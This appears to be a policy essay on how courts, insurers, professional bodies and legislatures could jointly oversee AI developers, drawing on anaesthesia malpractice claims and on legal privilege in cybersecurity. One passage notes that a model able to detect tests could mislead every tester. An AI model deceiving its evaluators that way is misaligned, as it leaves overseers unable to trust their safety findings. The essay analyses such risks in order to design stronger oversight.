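
It would also be hard to decide when the government had to pay. A reactor accident is easy to identify, but an AI failure might appear as thousands of separate losses in different industries. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance what would trigger payment and name an official to certify that it has happened.

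The government could restore the missing incentive by charging for its promise. In the example, a fair price would be about $1.97 billion a year. Taking the precaution would halve that price, saving the developer far more than the $500 million cost. But officials would have to estimate the same unseen risk that makes Weil's damages so difficult, and in other schemes they have tended to charge flat rates, which don't reward care.

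Still, the government would probably have to help after a disaster of this size even if it had not promised to. An explicit promise at least lets it set terms beforehand. It could require developers to pay with all their own assets before public money is used and, since money cannot undo some harms, to admit inspectors.

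## Whether overlapping checks strengthen or weaken one another

A government inspector at an AI developer may read the same safety report as the insurer's inspector and a court's expert. If the report is wrong, all three may miss the same danger. Whether several overseers do better than one depends on where each gets its information and whether each makes the others' work easier or harder.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

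Suppose a professional body, a court and an insurer each miss 30 per cent of the dangers at a developer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a given danger is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

Now suppose that all three checks miss 20 per cent of dangers because they rely on the same false report from the developer. If each still misses 30 per cent overall, it must miss another 10 per cent for other reasons, which is 12.5 per cent of the remaining 80 per cent. All three rarely miss the same danger in those remaining cases, so together they miss about 20 per cent of dangers, more than seven times as many as if they failed independently.

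| Checks | Dangers that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One check | 30% |
| Three with independent errors | 2.7% |
| Three that share the developer's report | 20.2% |
| Ten that share the developer's report | 20.0% |
| Three that share the report, plus one with its own source that misses 60% | 12.1% |

Having separate sources of information matters more than the number of checks. The extra check in the last row is a poor one, but it helps far more than seven more checks that rely on the developer's report.

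These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI oversight. But overseers do share sources. For example, the United Nations panel relied on METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in.

Different testers may not provide independent information, because a model that can detect tests could mislead all of them. At least one overseer should therefore rely on evidence other than test results.

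### How anaesthetists learned from insurers' files

The best example of professional bodies, courts and insurers working together comes from American anaesthesia. In the mid-1980s the specialty faced a safety crisis and a malpractice insurance crisis at once, according to *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021). Ellison Pierce and a small group of colleagues responded by founding the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). Within the American Society of Anesthesiologists, they also set up committees on standards and safety and began studying closed malpractice claims, which are claims that had been dropped, settled or decided in court.

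*Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986) describes a study in which insurers opened their files to practising anaesthetists. The anaesthetists judged whether the care had been adequate and whether monitors then on the market would have prevented the injury. The idea came from a lawyer, who suggested to a trainee anaesthetist that insurers' files might show what was going wrong.

In 29 of the first 432 claims, a patient died or suffered brain damage because a breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe and nobody had noticed. In 18 of these cases, staff had listened to both sides of the chest, which should have revealed the mistake. A single hospital would probably have seen too few such accidents to learn how unreliable the check was.

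The reviewers also estimated that two monitors would have prevented 20 per cent of the complications in a subset of 156 claims. One, the pulse oximeter, measures oxygen in the blood, and the other measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. Those preventable complications accounted for $13 million of the $24 million that insurers had paid.

Harvard's anaesthesia department introduced monitoring standards in 1985, drawing partly on 13 years of loss records. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued national standards the following year. No American law made them compulsory, but almost every anaesthetist adopted them.

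Insurers then rewarded doctors who followed the standards. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports that a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts offered them discounts of up to 20 per cent from 1987. It also lowered its risk rating for anesthesiologists, which helped cut their annual premium before the discount from $24,268 to $17,219 by July 1990. The insurer had been receiving six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. It received two in the 26 months from January 1988, one of which was caused by an equipment fault.

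Anaesthetists' premiums at Harvard fell by 33 per cent in 1989, according to APSF's *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, although part of the fall came from a cut that applied to every specialty.

### How much the standards achieved

The most striking reported fall in deaths is from one in 10,000 anaesthetics to one in 200,000. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* traces this figure to a review that credited safety measures with the improvement but gave no evidence that it was statistically significant. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, examined published death rates from 1966 to 2000 and recent records from two university practices. He found that mortality had stayed fairly stable in recent decades and that differing definitions made studies hard to compare. He thought there was too little evidence to support the reported decline.

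Harvard's own record is encouraging but limited. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* describes a study that found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in more than a million cases between 1976 and 1988. Only one happened after the hospitals adopted the standards. At the earlier rate of about one a year, about three would have happened in that period, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

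A trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients found no difference in deaths or complications, although the device revealed more episodes of low oxygen. This is weaker evidence against the standards than it sounds, because at one anaesthetic death in 10,000, a trial of that size would have about two deaths in total, too few to show whether a monitor had prevented any.

The pattern of claims is better evidence that monitoring helped. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) reports that breathing problems caused 36 per cent of claims from the 1970s but 14 per cent of those from the 1990s. Claims for misplaced breathing tubes that went unnoticed almost disappeared. The shares due to heart and circulation problems and to faulty equipment changed little. Better drugs and training would probably have reduced several kinds of accident, but the largest fall was in the kind that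 the new monitors could detect.

The insurers' discounts may have mattered less than the standards. A Colorado insurer that published safety guidelines without requiring or rewarding compliance also reported fewer claims.

The main difficulty for AI is that claims data arrive too slowly. An injury took an average of five years to enter the anaesthesia claims database, and a developer would have replaced its model several times by then. Anaesthetists could also buy pulse oximeters once they understood the problem, whereas AI safety has no equivalent device. Old claims could still reveal failures that recur across models, such as staff ignoring alerts.

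Anaesthetists pooled records of past accidents from claim files, but somebody still had to watch each patient, so sharing the files did not make their checks less independent. AI overseers could similarly share records of past incidents and still judge for themselves whether the next model is safe.

### When lawyers keep findings off paper

Cybersecurity companies also investigate many incidents, but much of what they learn is not shared. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and technical investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). After an attack, a company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the investigators. This is partly so that their work is covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications made for legal advice out of court, or by a related protection for documents prepared for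 litigation.

In 2020 a court refused to protect an investigator's report on a breach at the bank Capital One from disclosure. Many lawyers concluded that it was safest to have no report at all. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always wanted a written final report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than 5 per cent of the time, because it would have to list all the client's mistakes.

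Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. If an investigator listed nine improvements and the company made only three, a later victim could use the list to show that the company had been careless. The threat of liability, which should encourage companies to fix their weaknesses, gave them a reason not to write those weaknesses down.

Insurers almost never received written findings, even though they paid for the investigation. Lawyers briefed them by telephone, and one broker said some lawyers showed slides but would not let insurers copy or photograph them. An underwriter whose company lost heavily to ransomware in 2020 said the company had rebuilt its pricing model from "my understanding and not from real data".

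Insurers put up with this partly because they also pay if a victim sues, so a damaging report could cost them money. They also feared losing customers to less demanding competitors. Trout's plan for a single specialised insurer would remove the worry about competitors, but that insurer would still have to pay if the report helped a claimant win.

Regulators, outside auditors and the companies' own technical staff had similar trouble. Some lawyers limited investigators' findings to a few senior people, leaving out employees who might have used them to prevent another attack. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, because several overseers could receive the same incomplete account from the same lawyer.

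Interviews cannot show how common these practices are across the industry. Lawyers had some good reasons for caution, since investigators' first theories are often wrong. But most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit, so companies were giving up useful knowledge to guard against a fairly unlikely event. The advice was still circulating in January 2026, when a legal journal republished Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, which tells companies to prioritize privilege from the start of their response.

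AI developers have the same incentive. Privilege does not normally protect the underlying facts, so a claimant suing OpenAI over the July break-in could still demand the agents' transcripts. But without an expert's written analysis, the claimant might not know where to look in them.

### How each centre affects the others

Lawsuits encouraged learning in anaesthesia but discouraged it in cybersecurity, partly because anaesthetists studied claims after they had closed, when disclosure could do less damage to the defence. Hospitals also had patient records, whereas a company hit by a cyberattack can often choose whether anyone writes an account of it. The table shows how each centre can help or hinder the other two.

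| Influence | How it can help | How it can hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Professional body on courts | Its standard guides a judge on what reasonable care required | A lax standard excuses a careless defendant |
| Professional body on insurers | It identifies precautions that insurers can reward | Insurers all adopt one checklist and miss the same dangers |
| Courts on professional body | Trials uncover facts that it can use in disciplinary cases | Fear of lawsuits stops members from recording mistakes |
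| Courts on insurers | The threat of damages makes developers want cover | Unpredictable awards lead insurers to exclude AI losses |
| Insurers on courts | They provide money to pay victims | They settle cases and keep the facts secret |
| Insurers on professional body | They share claim files and charge careful members less | Lawyers protecting a claim keep findings from the profession |

A settled case can still be useful if the insurer later opens its file. The closed claims study included many settled cases, and the reviewers learned from them even though no court had ruled on what happened. A law could require similar openness in AI settlements by letting the parties keep the amount secret but not the technical cause.

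Professional standards help courts most when they require more than current custom. The anaesthesia standards, for example, required more than many doctors had been doing. A standard that only described what the leading AI developers already did would excuse them.

### Who supplies the shared rules

Professional bodies, courts and insurers can each supply only part of the general rules that Vincent Ostrom thought independent centres need. A professional body can bind only its members, and an insurer can set terms only in its own policies. Judges can interpret the law of evidence only one case at a time and cannot easily create a national system for reporting incidents.

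Private rules can work where companies have no real alternative to accepting them. Companies that handle payment cards agree by contract that a certified investigator will examine any breach involving card data and report to the card industry's council, and lawyers cannot withhold that report. An AI insurer could demand similar reports if the law required developers to buy cover and every insurer had to ask for them.

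Otherwise, a legislature will have to set the rules. Schwarcz and colleagues propose such a law for cybersecurity. It would keep work done in response to an attack confidential, whether or not a lawyer directed it, and restrict the use of later repairs as evidence of carelessness. In return, companies would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Claimants would lose access to some candid internal opinions but gain facts that companies now often leave unrecorded.

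This would suit AI well, provided the law also required developers to keep their test records and write down the cause of each serious incident. The law should also specify whose order prevails when two overseers disagree. If an insurer told a developer to delete a dangerous model and a court wanted it kept as evidence, the court's order should prevail and the model should be locked away.

A legislature that made these rules would have considerable power, but professional bodies, courts and insurers would still decide separately whether a particular developer had been careful or a particular model was safe. The greater danger is that a bad shared rule can weaken all three at once. Legal privilege, for example, exists so that people can speak frankly to their lawyers, but in cybersecurity it has also kept insurers, regulators and auditors from learning about attacks.

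### Duplication and conflicting demands

Vincent and Elinor Ostrom also used their comparison with markets to defend duplication, because firms compete only if they serve the same customers. That defence is weak for expensive model tests, where the same few experts might have to repeat work for several overseers. Duplication also may not last, since the police agencies in Elinor Ostrom's research mostly divided the work between them, and AI overseers short of experts would be tempted to do the same. That would save money but remove the second check that overlap is supposed to provide.

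Conflicting demands can do more harm, because a company that must answer to many authorities may tell each of them less. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the Federal Trade Commission often asks for everything a company has given to other government bodies, which gives companies a reason to say less to law enforcement. A regulator similarly complained that companies expect anything they share with one part of government to reach all of it. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting a developer report an incident once to all its overseers, and by stating which of them may use the report to impose penalties.

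Having many overseers can also leave nobody clearly responsible. McGinnis (2011) accepts that institutional diversity helps different groups act together but obscures what each official is accountable for. The law could give each AI overseer at least one duty it could not pass to the others, such as searching a developer's incident records every three months.

### Choosing the most lenient overseer

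The effect of adding overseers depends heavily on how many must approve a release. Suppose again that three overseers each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly reject 10 per cent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Approval needed | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 30% | 10% |
| All three | 2.7% | 27.1% |
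| Any two of the three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 65.7% | 0.1% |

If a developer needs only one approval and can try each overseer in turn, having three overseers is far worse than having one, because a dangerous model is approved if any of them makes a mistake. It would be worse still if overseers competed to be lenient, as auditors may when the developer chooses and pays them.

Requiring all three approvals protects the public best, but it blocks more than a quarter of safe models. That may be justified for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not for an ordinary chatbot update. Requiring any two is a sensible compromise for less severe risks, since it protects the public better than a single overseer does and blocks fewer safe models.

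Developers could still shop around within each category, for example by trying several insurers until one offered cover. A simple safeguard would be to require them to tell each new insurer or auditor about every earlier refusal and the reasons for it. The new overseer could disagree with the refusal, but could not later claim to have been unaware of it.
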